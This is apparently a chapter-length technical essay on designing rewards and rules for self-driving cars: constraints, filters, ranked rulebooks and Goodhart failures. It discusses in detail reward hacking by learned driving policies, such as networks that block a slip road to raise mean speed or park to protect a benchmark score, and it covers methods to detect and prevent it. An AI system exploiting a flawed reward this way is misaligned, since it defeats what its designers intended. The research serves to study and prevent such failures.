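The learning algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current value of λ, and then it compares the measured average cost, C̄, with the limit and adjusts λ:

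λ ← max(0, λ + η(C̄ − d))

The constant η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. λ rises when the policy breaks the rule too often, which increases the penalty for violations, and falls when the policy is well within the limit.

Suppose half of the vans drive off after 10 seconds and half stay all day, and the car can tell which is which. Crossing gains 10 points at a van that soon leaves and 60 points at one that stays. With λ at 0, the car crosses at every van, on 2% of trips, which is 0.01 above the limit. If η is 400, λ rises by 4 after each round, to 4, 8 and then 12. At 12, the penalty for crossing is larger than the 10 points gained at a van that soon leaves. The car then crosses only at the vans that stay all day, on 1% of trips, and λ stops changing because that rate equals the limit.

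From then on, the policy drives as if the designer had set a penalty of 12 points. The algorithm finds this penalty, called the multiplier, and the designer only has to choose the limit. This is an advantage over choosing weights by intuition, because she can justify "one crossing per 100 trips" to a regulator much more easily than "12 points".

Her limit applies only to the average, though. If all vans were alike, a policy could meet it by crossing at random in front of half of them. This matters more for crashes. With a limit of one crash per 100,000 trips, a policy could drive 99 trips with no risk of a crash and take a 1-in-1,000 risk on the hundredth by pulling out in front of an oncoming car. The average would be exactly at the limit, but the oncoming driver would face a risk 100 times the limit.

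The limit also applies only to the traffic in training. If the trained car moves to a town where vans block the lane on one trip in 10, it will still act on a penalty of 12 and cross on one trip in 20, five times the limit. The multiplier for crashes, λ, is also hard to adjust because crashes are rare. It drifts down during the long stretches without a crash and jumps when one happens.

### Filters and the lack of a permitted action

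A filter can apply a limit to every action instead of to the average. It checks each action the policy proposes before it reaches the controls, and replaces any that it classes as unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors proposed a similar way to enforce hard limits in 2016. In their design, the learned part decides what the car should try to do, such as overtake, and a planner that doesn't learn works out a path within fixed safety limits.

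For the van, a filter could calculate how much clear road the car needs to pass. If passing takes six seconds and uses 40 metres of the oncoming lane, and an approaching car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 90 metres in that time, the filter blocks the manoeuvre whenever that car is less than 130 metres away. The policy can't override the block, however much time passing would save the passenger. But the filter is reliable only if its estimates are accurate. If the approaching car is actually travelling at 20 metres per second, passing requires 160 metres, so the 130-metre limit is too short.

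Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, use control barrier functions, a mathematical tool that can serve as such a filter. In its simplest form, the method takes the distance to spare, h, and lets it shrink by no more than a fixed share per second:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

If α is 0.5 per second, a car 20 metres from the limit may approach it at up to 10 metres per second, and a car 4 metres away at up to 2. The car can therefore get close to the limit but never cross it. Xiao and colleagues use a more complex version because their controls change the car's acceleration and steering rate, which affect the distance only after a delay.

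A filter cannot choose an action when its rules forbid every option. Suppose the car is alongside the van when a motorcycle turns out of a side street towards it. Returning to its own lane would hit the van, continuing would hit the motorcycle, and braking would leave the car stopped in the motorcycle's path. A filter that forbids all three has nothing to send to the controls. Xiao and colleagues report that calculations with barrier functions can easily run into this problem, especially when they include the limits of the car's brakes and steering.

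A safety filter can leave the car with no permitted action. Designers can add a fallback for that case, such as braking as hard as possible, or make the filter check further ahead and allow an action only if a safe continuation exists. But a filter that is built for the worst case at every side street may never let the car pull out. Rulebooks always leave an action to choose because they rank all outcomes, including the bad ones.

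### How a rulebook compares drives

Censi and colleagues define a rulebook as a set of rules, each with a violation score, ranked in a priority order that may be partial. The designer can give two rules the same rank or leave them unranked relative to each other. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on a higher-priority rule.

Their example is close to the van, except that the obstacle leaves just enough room to squeeze past. The car has four possible paths, which the researchers score on four rules (1 means a violation):

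| | Stop behind | Squeeze past in lane | Cross the line | Cross by a longer path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle blocks the path | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Too close to the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Path length | Shortest | Short | Long | Longest |

The rule against being blocked has the highest priority and path length has the lowest. Clearance and lane keeping are in between, with no order between them. Stopping is the worst option because it is the only one that breaks the top rule. Crossing by the shorter path is better than crossing by the longer one because they differ only in length. The rulebook gives no order between squeezing past and crossing, because squeezing past does worse on clearance and crossing does worse on lane keeping.

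Censi and colleagues treat such incomparable drives as useful. A regulator could fix the priorities that matter and leave the rest to manufacturers. A planner still has to pick one path, so someone has to complete the order before the car drives. The researchers allow three operations for this:

- Priority refinement ranks two rules that had no order between them. If clearance goes above lane keeping, the car crosses the line. If lane keeping goes above clearance, it squeezes past.
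- Rule aggregation merges two rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights.
- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the others.

They prove that none of these operations can reverse a preference the rulebook already expresses. Adding a rule anywhere else could reverse one. For example, a new rule against sharp steering at the top of the list might leave the car stuck behind the obstacle again. With this restriction, developers can write one rulebook for many countries and then add local detail without reversing the shared preferences.

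Combining rules within a rank means weighting them against each other again. In one of the researchers' experiments, the car had to change lanes before a junction, but a stationary vehicle was in the way. They combined the rule against changing lanes too near the junction with a rule against turning away from the lane's direction, and the car's path depended on the weight they gave the turning rule.

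nuTonomy's production software contained about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups.

### Fault against harm

Another of their examples changes the blocked-lane scenario so that a crash is unavoidable. The car is too close to the object to stop, and an oncoming vehicle is in the other lane. The researchers split the rule against collisions into one rule for crashes that would be the car's fault and a lower-ranked rule for crashes that somebody else causes. The car then hits the object in its own lane instead of swerving into the oncoming vehicle. In their view, this fully captures the concept behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

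They tested the idea with the planning software of a Renault Zoe research car. They gave the planner false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared, so it could not avoid a crash. When all collisions counted equally and the score was the speed at impact, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When fault was ranked first, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

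Ranking fault first therefore led to a faster impact. The paper doesn't report the speeds, but its figures imply a straight-line impact at about 4 metres per second. One more metre of braking would lower that to about 3.4. The difference is small here, but an agent following a strict ranking would make the same choice if it were large.

There are good reasons to give fault some weight. Swerving moves the danger from someone who created it to someone who did nothing wrong. Cars that keep to their lane in an emergency are also easier for others to predict. And a car that always swerved to reduce the total harm would let reckless drivers shift their risks to everyone else.

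But a strict ranking takes this much too far. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road without looking, and the car can avoid her only by scraping a parked car. The car would be at fault for the scrape but might not be for hitting her. If avoiding fault ranks first, the car hits her to avoid the scrape. Fault is also a legal judgement that courts may take months to reach, and it matters more to a manufacturer facing a lawsuit than to the person who gets hurt.

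It seems better to rank serious injury first and use fault to choose between outcomes that are about equally harmful, though this requires a definition of "about equally". Censi and colleagues say their examples are illustrations, not the exact rules of nuTonomy's cars. They also say that engineers shouldn't settle the priorities on safety and liability, which need public debate and regulation.

### Planning with ranked rules

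Xiao and colleagues combined rulebooks with barrier functions so that, when no action is permitted, the planner can give up the least important rules first. For every pair of rules, the designer must rank one above the other or treat them as equal. The program first looks for controls that satisfy every rule. If there are none, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group and breaks those rules as little as possible. If that fails too, it works upwards through further groups and combinations of groups. Three groups give eight combinations, and each additional group doubles the number.

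The researchers tried this with eight rules. They covered clearance from pedestrians, parked vehicles and moving vehicles, staying in the lane and on the road, maximum and minimum speed, and comfort. Minimum speed had the lowest priority. In one simulated street with a pedestrian, a parked vehicle and a moving one, the car couldn't keep its distance from both vehicles without slowing down. The program relaxed the minimum speed and found a drive that broke no other rule. That drive had a violation score of 0.539, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.682 for a drive the researchers sketched by hand.

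Another test was nearly the same as the van example. A parked vehicle was in the way, and a pedestrian had just got out of it. The program relaxed only the minimum speed rule, so the car stopped behind the parked vehicle and stayed there. This was the best possible drive under the ranking, which put lane keeping above minimum speed and had no rule about being stuck. The researchers thought this might not be desirable, so they also relaxed lane keeping and comfort, and the car went around the vehicle.

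### Learning with ranked rules

Reinforcement learning can also use a ranking. In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2018) gave their agent four objectives in order of priority: valid lane changes, safety, traffic rules, and comfort and speed. The agent learns separate Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow each action, for safety and traffic rules. The other two objectives use hand-written rules.

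In thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, the agent first discards every action that is less safe than the safest one by more than a threshold. It then filters the remaining actions in the same way using the traffic-rule objective, and chooses among those left based on comfort and speed. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

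Two actions almost never have exactly equal safety values, so without the threshold, safety alone would determine every action. *Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets the threshold as a fraction of the best safety value. If the safest action scores 10 and the fraction is 0.9, the agent can choose the best action for speed among those that score at least 9 on safety.

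Li and Czarnecki trained their agents at a simulated junction of a major and a minor road and tested them on 1,000 random drives. They compared an agent with a single weighted reward, another with ranked objectives, and a third that had ranked objectives and also learned a separate safety estimate for each nearby vehicle. The table shows how often each kind of violation occurred.

| | Weighted sum | Ranked | Ranked, with an estimate per vehicle |
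|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 32.9% | 10.9% | 3.6% |
| Failure to yield | 8.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Turn from the wrong lane | 16.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |

The improvement is large, but ranking alone may not explain it. The ranked agents had hand-written rules for lane changes, comfort and speed, while the weighted agent had to learn everything. The researchers tried several sets of weights without much success but acknowledge that a good set might exist. They also adjusted the safety threshold by hand after training. Even the best agent crashed in one drive out of 28, so the results are better evidence of how fast the agents learned than of how safely a finished one would drive.

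The loss that the threshold allows can also add up over a drive. Li and Czarnecki set the threshold at 0.2 during training, on a scale where a collision counts as 1. They guarantee that the total loss of safety value will stay below the threshold divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ were 0.99, that bound would equal 20 collisions, which is too high to offer any protection.

Bogdoll and colleagues trained agents to drive in blocked lanes, using 1,000 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. Each scenario has an 80-metre route with an object somewhere in the lane. The reward penalises collisions, leaving the lane and leaving the road. All three penalties normally have a coefficient of 1. When the car approaches an obstacle, the coefficients for leaving the lane and leaving the road drop to 0.1, while the one for collisions stays at 1. Of the 40,000 training steps, the agent spent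 the first 3,000 on normal driving before moving on to blocked lanes.

This reward is a weighted sum whose weights change with the situation, although the researchers call it a hierarchical rulebook. A large enough gain on other terms could therefore still outweigh a collision. The reward also relies on the simulator for exact information about when an obstacle is near. On a real road, a program would have to recognise from sensor data when the exception applies, and falsely detecting an obstacle would lower the penalty for leaving a clear lane.

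The agents couldn't solve the task when they controlled steering and acceleration directly, and the changing weights made no clear difference. Performance improved most when the agent instead chose a whole path and learned with DreamerV3, an algorithm that builds its own model of the environment. The changing weights then raised its scores further, though it still failed some scenarios, mostly by returning to its lane too early. Because the agent already did fairly well with the full penalties, the exception probably helped it learn a manoeuvre that was worth making despite them. The scenario description includes no oncoming traffic, so the results don't show whether the agent would wait for another car to pass.

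*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses ranked rules to test driving agents instead of training them. The benchmark has 19 objectives and includes dangerous situations reconstructed from real collision reports. It combines the ranked rules into a single score by giving each rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules below it. With four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds 8, which is more than the 7 for breaking all the others.

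A weighted sum can reproduce a strict ranking of rules as long as each rule counts only as broken or kept. Chang and colleagues also score how severely each rule is broken, but no fixed weights can reproduce a strict ranking when those scores vary continuously. However large the top rule's weight is, a small enough breach of that rule will count for less than a serious breach of a lower-ranked one.

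### Tiny breaches and tiny risks

That property of strict rankings can produce absurd choices. Xiao and colleagues also used their program to judge existing drives, failing any drive for which it could find a better alternative. In the street with the parked vehicle, a hand-drawn drive had violation scores of 0.025 for lane keeping and 0.01 for clearance from moving vehicles. The program found an alternative that scored 0.028 for lane keeping and 0.742 for minimum speed. It failed the original because clearance ranks higher, even though the clearance breach was tiny and the alternative was far below the minimum speed for much of the way. The researchers recognise that their test could fail too many drives over slight differences and suggest adding a "provisional pass".

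Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Censi and colleagues rank drives whose outcomes are known, but a planner has to act before the outcome is known. Every trip carries more risk of a crash than staying parked. If the top rule is to minimise the expected harm from collisions, no amount of progress can make up for the extra risk, and the best policy is to stay parked.

To get the car moving, the designer has to treat small risks as zero. Suppose she ignores any crash risk below 1 in 10 million per manoeuvre. A 10 km trip with 100 manoeuvres just under that threshold has a crash risk of about 1 in 100,000, or about one crash per million kilometres. The threshold sets an acceptable crash rate, much as a penalty weight does, but it is easier to check because it is already a probability.

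A threshold gives the car no reason to choose the safer of two manoeuvres when both carry a risk below 1 in 10 million, so the car might use up the whole allowance to save a tenth of a second. A weighted sum would still favour the safer manoeuvre if it were only slightly slower. A designer can reduce this problem by adding a weighted penalty for the remaining risk, but must then choose a weight again.

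### Choosing the order

Someone also has to decide how to rank the rules. Chang and colleagues describe two real incidents. In one, a scooter rider fell into the road and a Waymo car swerved left, almost into the oncoming lane. In the other, a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Few people would object to avoiding the rider, but the researchers interpret the Tesla's maneuver as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. The maneuver alone doesn't establish that ranking, since a planner that misclassified the puddle as a solid obstacle might have done the same.

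One way to check a ranking of rules is to ask people which drives they prefer. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed 65 people pairs of simulated drives through the same traffic and asked which drive was more reasonable. The participants had at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs. The drives were deliberately imperfect. They broke four rules on average, and only about 4% broke none.

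Annotators often agreed, with more than 90% choosing the same drive in 763 pairs. In another 180 pairs, the split was 60 to 40 or closer, so no ranking could satisfy everyone.

Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the crowd's answers. Collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users were at the top, followed by collisions with vehicles, and there was no separate rule about fault. The rulebook couldn't rank the two drives in 118 of the pairs, mostly because one drive came too close to a vehicle on the left and the other to a vehicle on the right, and the experts hadn't ranked those two rules against each other. On the rest, it agreed with the crowd's overall preference 78.9% of the time and chose the less popular drive in about 330 pairs. The median agreement for individual annotators was 84.1%.

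One pair of drives suggests that strict ranking caused some of these errors. One drive passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, while the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the same drive, apparently the one that strayed. The rulebook ranks staying on the correct side above clearance from vehicles, so on those two rules alone it would have chosen the drive that passed too close.

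The study tests whether a ranking matches people's opinions, not whether it prevents crashes. The annotators watched videos, which made it hard to judge speed and comfort, and sometimes whether the car had hit something. The simulated streets were sunny and had no cyclists, traffic lights or stop signs. The other vehicles followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so an oncoming driver wouldn't brake for a car that pulled out round a van.

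## How stronger optimisation exploits a flawed traffic reward

Weights, constraints and rankings all rely on measurements, and a measurement can match the true objective on ordinary drives but not on the drives that an optimiser finds. For example, a road authority that wants short journey times on a motorway might use the mean speed of all the cars as its proxy, because journeys are usually quicker when traffic moves fast.

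Suppose 20 cars are on a 2.6 km stretch and one more is about to join from a slip road. If it merges, the others slow down to make room, and all 21 cars travel at 26 metres per second and take 100 seconds each. If it stops on the slip road, the other 20 can travel at 28 metres per second. The mean speed across all 21 cars rises from 26 to 26.7, so an optimiser that maximises mean speed will keep the car stopped indefinitely. The 20 drivers save about 7 seconds each, or 143 seconds in total, so the total journey time is worse once the stopped car is more than 143 seconds late.

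Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a slip road. The authority could therefore find that speed and journey time correlate almost perfectly in years of traffic records, and still have chosen a proxy that fails as soon as someone optimises it.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divided failures under Goodhart's law into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise their scheme. The driving examples below are illustrations.

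Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose an engineer trains 100 policies that each crash once per 1,000 drives on average, and tests each of them on 1,000 drives. About 37 will finish without a crash. She picks one of those, although it is no safer than the rest. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest kind of failure to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. She would estimate the chosen policy's crash rate from all 100 tests, which average about one crash per 1,000 drives.

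Extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes behaviour outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Among human drivers on a motorway, those who leave longer gaps probably crash less. A policy trained to maximise the gap would slow to a crawl, and other cars might run into the back of it. The stopped car on the slip road is another example. This kind of failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

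Causal failure occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but improving the proxy doesn't improve the goal. Drivers who rarely brake hard may have fewer crashes because they notice hazards early. If a designer penalises hard braking, the policy may brake more gently without detecting hazards any earlier, and then stop too late.

In an adversarial failure, other people adapt to the driving policy. A policy that backs off whenever another car comes close may do well against recorded traffic, because recorded drivers can't react to it. On a real road, drivers could learn that it always gives way and cut in front of it, making its passengers late.

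The damage also depends on how large the errors in the proxy can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. For example, if a progress measure is always right to within a few metres, the cars with the best scores will still be ones that make good progress. But if a map fault credits a car with an extra kilometre each time it circles a certain roundabout, the best scores will all go to cars that keep circling, even if the fault rarely affects ordinary routes.

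### The motorway merge experiment

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained controllers on the merging problem in a traffic simulator. Most of the simulated cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving in which each car goes as fast as it can but slows down when too close to the car in front. A neural network set the acceleration of the rest, using the position and speed of each car it controlled and of the vehicles directly ahead and behind. The true objective was short commutes with little acceleration. The proxy reward replaced commute time with the mean speed of all the vehicles.

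The researchers trained networks of many sizes on the same proxy and scored each on the true objective to see what happens as the optimiser becomes more capable. Depending on the experiment, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. At that size, the proxy score rose sharply and the true score fell sharply. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. Trends in the smaller networks gave little warning of it. The threshold size is specific to this simulator and training method, so it can't be used to predict how large a network would have to be to do the same on a real road.

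One of the researchers labelled each network by its true score, averaged over five runs. Excluding ambiguous cases, 16 networks trained on mean speed were acceptable and 7 were problematic. The acceptable network that the researchers used as their trusted example had a single hidden layer of four units.

They also tried three other flawed proxies in traffic:

| Proxy | Flaw | Did the true score fall? | Was the change sudden? |
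|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration penalty too small | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Lane-change penalty too small | Wrong weight | Yes | Yes |
| Mean speed instead of commute time | Wrong quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Only part of the road | Yes | Yes |

Other forms of capability mattered besides network size. In one traffic test, the researchers kept the network the same but rounded its accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true score.

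Stronger optimisation doesn't always do harm, though. The study covered nine flawed proxies in four simulated tasks, including pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. The true score fell for five of the proxies, suddenly in four cases. In the video game, larger networks trained on a proxy that rewarded surviving without shooting also got higher true scores, because they steered better.

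Checking correlation with the true objective in advance wouldn't have caught the bad proxy in most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, because reward hacking occurred despite a strong positive correlation. The exception was mean speed at the merge, the study's best-known example, which had a negative correlation over 30 drives and so gave the check its best chance of working.

The researchers then tested whether detector programs could spot the problematic networks without seeing their true scores. Each detector measured how far a network's chosen actions differed from those of the trusted network. The usual measure is how often a detector gives a random problematic network a higher alarm score than a random acceptable one, so guessing would achieve 50%. For the networks trained on mean speed, the three main detectors achieved 53%, 55% and 71%. Detection is difficult partly because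 a network can also differ from the trusted one by driving better.

These networks were tiny by current standards, but much larger planners can show a similar gap when researchers optimise them for a benchmark score, as Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *When the Score Becomes the Target*.

### Correlations that break under optimisation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on the way designers choose proxies. A designer has some familiar behaviour in mind, such as ordinary human driving, and picks a measure that works for it. The researchers call the policy that produces this behaviour the base policy. Their definition has two parts:

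- A measure counts as a proxy if its reward has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

The first part of the definition excludes measures that nobody would sensibly choose. Rewarding long commutes would produce long commutes, but that is a design mistake rather than reward hacking. The second part sets ordinary driving as the threshold, since a designer whose optimised policy does worse than that would have been better off without it. The definition therefore depends heavily on the base policy. If the base policy runs red lights, an optimised policy that runs them equally often, and is no worse otherwise, isn't reward hacking.

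For the merge, Laidlaw and colleagues used a base policy that imitates the Intelligent Driver Model. Under this policy, higher mean speed went with shorter commutes, whereas Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation. The two results are compatible because the correlation between two rewards depends on the driving used to measure it. Pan and colleagues used driving by networks being trained on the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues used human-like driving.

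Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a new policy π improves the true reward:

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, P) − J(π₀, P)] / σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²) }

Here π₀ is the base policy, R is the true reward and P is the proxy. J is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. The left side is the true improvement, which the designer can't see. On the right, the first term in the braces is the improvement in the proxy. The last term is a penalty that grows as the new policy visits situations that were rare under the base policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures this difference. It is the average of

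(share of time under π) / (share of time under π₀) − 1

over the situations and actions in which π spends its time.

Suppose cars under the base policy are stationary on the slip road 1% of the time, and r is 0.8. If a new policy raises this to 2%, χ² is about 0.01 and the penalty is 0.06. Any gain in the proxy above 0.06 standard deviations then guarantees some true improvement. If the new policy raises it to 50%, χ² is about 24 and the penalty is nearly 3, so the proxy would have to improve by nearly 3 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any true improvement. If cars never stopped on the slip road under the base policy, the bound wouldn't apply.

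This suggests a method of training, called regularisation, in which the algorithm maximises the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

maximise J(π, P) − λ√χ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. An easier version compares only the actions that the two policies would choose in the same situation. However, small differences in action can add up. A car that brakes slightly harder than usual at every moment will soon be stationary. The researchers prove that a penalty on actions alone can't guarantee a true improvement, whatever its strength.

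The table shows their results for the merge. Scores are medians over five training runs, in thousands, and scores closer to zero mean shorter commutes. All three penalties use χ² at its best strength.

| Policy | True score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy with no penalty | −57.4 |
| Base policy (human-like driving) | −2.28 |
| Penalty on situations visited | −2.18 |
| Penalty on actions chosen | −1.29 |
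| Penalty on situations and actions together | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true objective | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the policy did about 25 times worse than human-like driving. The best penalty closed 84% of the gap between human-like driving and training on the true objective. The simpler penalty on actions closed 73%, so the advantage of the penalty based on the theory was small in this task. A penalty on situations alone barely helped. The insulin and pandemic tasks are better evidence for the theory, because the penalty on actions did not improve on the base policy in either.

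The score depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. With the penalty on situations and actions, the median score was −1.15 at the best strength and −54.4 at a quarter of that strength. Laidlaw and colleagues found the best strength using the true score, which a designer normally can't measure. The formula for λ doesn't solve this, because it requires r, and calculating r also requires the true reward. In this case the designer could watch the cars and easily see the blocked slip road, but she might miss subtler failures.

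A base policy that imitates people also carries their faults into the result. Suppose human drivers come to a full stop at only 5% of stop signs. Counting only what happens at stop signs, a policy that always stopped would have a χ² of 19. The penalty would discourage always stopping just as it discourages blocking the slip road, because it measures only how unusual a behaviour is. It would also discourage keeping a safe distance, since many human drivers follow too closely. The bound still holds for policies that make these improvements, but it can't distinguish improvements that are rare among people from reward hacking.

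### Stopping before the proxy fails

Another remedy is to stop training before increasing the proxy reward starts to make the true objective worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the difference between the proxy and the true objective as an angle, θ.

A policy's average reward is the share of time it spends in each situation multiplied by the reward there, added up over all situations. On a graph with one axis per situation, each policy is a point whose coordinates are these shares, and each reward function is a direction in which its score rises fastest. If the angle between the true reward's direction and the proxy's is less than 90°, a step straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true score.

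Training can't keep moving the policy in a straight line, because traffic and the laws of motion limit which points it can reach. At the edge of the possible region, training moves the policy along the edge in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If that direction is more than 90° from the true one, every further step lowers the true score. At the merge, the controller might first learn to drive smoothly, which improves both speed and commute times. Once smoother driving brings no further gain, blocking the slip road may be the only way left to raise the mean speed.

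The designer doesn't know the true direction, but she may be willing to assume that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. If training is moving at an angle α to the proxy's direction, the true direction could be up to α + θ from the direction of movement. She should therefore stop training when α + θ exceeds 90°. With θ = 30°, training can continue until its direction is 60° from the proxy's.

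In the paper's experiments, early stopping prevented the true score from falling in every case, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It gives up this much because the rule is designed for the worst true objective within θ, and the actual one is usually less bad. Early stopping works only if the designer's θ is large enough. She has no direct way to measure θ, and if she chooses a value close to 90° to be safe, training stops almost at once.

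### Inferring what the designer meant

The remaining remedies try to improve the reward itself with information from people. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the agent treats the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wanted. By Bayes' rule,

P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward)

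where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right depends on an assumption about designers. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that a designer is likely to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. It assumes nothing about how the proxy works elsewhere.

Suppose a designer rewards mean speed and tests the reward on a motorway without slip roads. Maximising speed and minimising commute time produce the same driving there, so either could be the true reward. When the agent later reaches a slip road, it can compare its options under both. Merging lowers mean speed by 0.7 metres per second in the earlier example, but blocking the slip road would be disastrous if the designer wanted short commutes, so a cautious agent merges. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this risk-averse behaviour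 in unfamiliar states and reports that it reduced reward hacking in the original experiments.

The assumption about the training environment is also the method's main weakness. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the controller blocked the slip road in the same merge it was trained on. An agent using inverse reward design would infer that the designer probably wanted the slip road blocked, since her reward produced that behaviour in training. The method also requires the true reward to be among the candidate rewards. A car that treats every unfamiliar state as dangerous may also be too cautious to be useful.

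Later work reduces the burden on the designer. The survey describes systems that ask her about the states where they are most uncertain. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them into one reward for all the environments. She could write the rewards for open motorway and for a merge separately, but she would still have to think of including a merge.

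### Repairing a reward with preferences

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that inverse reward design needs a proxy that already works well in training. Their method starts with a proxy that may fail badly there, and adds a learned correction, g:

repaired reward = proxy + g

The correction is a neural network, which begins at zero. Each round of repair has four steps:

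1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Pair its drives with drives by a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers.
3. Ask people which drive in each pair they prefer.
4. Adjust g so that the repaired reward agrees with their answers.

The method assumes that people sometimes give inconsistent answers. If drives A and B have true returns G_A and G_B, the probability that someone prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(G_A − G_B)). For example, if the returns differ by 2 points, people choose the better drive 88% of the time.

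If the proxy ranks a blocked slip road above human-like merging but a person prefers the merging, g can correct the ranking by raising the reward for the merging or lowering it for the blocked slip road. The researchers add a training term that favours lowering the reward, and another that keeps g near zero on pairs the proxy already ranks correctly. Both terms fade over successive rounds, in case the proxy makes other kinds of errors.

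This limits how far human faults spread into the reward. Human-like driving may be better than blocking a slip road and still include faults such as tailgating. When the researchers removed the two terms, the repaired reward wrongly credited poor actions by the reference policy, and performance became less stable.

On the merge, the method outperformed its reference policy, which was trained on a few demonstrations by the Intelligent Driver Model, and was more stable than the alternatives. Training for longer on the repaired reward gave the same or better results, so the cars didn't soon start exploiting a new loophole. But in the insulin task, longer training eventually made performance worse.

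The method had the least advantage in the merging task. In the other three tasks, it beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin at some stage of training. In merging it never did, and after two rounds it only matched a method that ignored the proxy and learned the whole reward from preferences. The experiments therefore show that preferences can repair a bad driving reward, but not that repairing it works better than learning a new one from preferences alone.

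The reference policy matters less here than in regularisation, because the trained policy doesn't have to stay close to it. Even with a random reference policy, the method matched or beat the alternatives. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. Under strong assumptions, including error-free preferences, once further rounds stop changing the repaired policy, it will do at least as well as the reference policy, which may itself drive badly.

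In these experiments, a program rather than people generated the preferences from the true objective, with some random errors. Real people would have to watch two traffic simulations, each 300 time steps long, and judge which had the shorter average commute. They might well prefer the one in which most cars move quickly, which would repeat the flaw in the proxy. People can also correct only the faults they see. They would see a blocked slip road in every drive by a policy that has learned to block it, but a fault that causes one crash per million kilometres would almost never appear in the drives they compare.

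## Benchmark scores used as training rewards

Collecting enough human comparisons to repair a driving reward is slow, so many researchers train on a benchmark score instead. A benchmark already has a formula for scoring a drive, and other researchers accept it as a fair test. Training on it also avoids the mismatch between reward and test that lowered the Tartu policies' scores in CARLA. But benchmark designers wrote these formulas to compare systems trained in other ways, and the formulas may no longer rank systems fairly once people optimise for them.

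### CARLA's driving score and the parked car

For most of its history, CARLA's public leaderboard scored each route as

driving score = percentage of the route completed × infraction factor

The infraction factor starts at 1. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6, hitting a fixed object by 0.65 and running a red light by 0.7. The final result is the average over all routes. A car that stops permanently keeps the points it already has. In the tests that *End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Semantic Depth Cloud Mapping and Multi-agent* (2022) describes, the simulator ended a route after 180 seconds without any action.

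Suppose a car has completed 60% of its route without an infraction. If it parks there, it scores 60 × 1 = 60. If it finishes the route but hits one pedestrian on the way, it scores 100 × 0.5 = 50. Parking scores higher than finishing with one more infraction whenever the completed share of the route is larger than the factor for that infraction. A red-light violation has a factor of 0.7, so finishing with one scores 70, which is more than the car would get by parking at 60% but less than it would get by parking at 75%.

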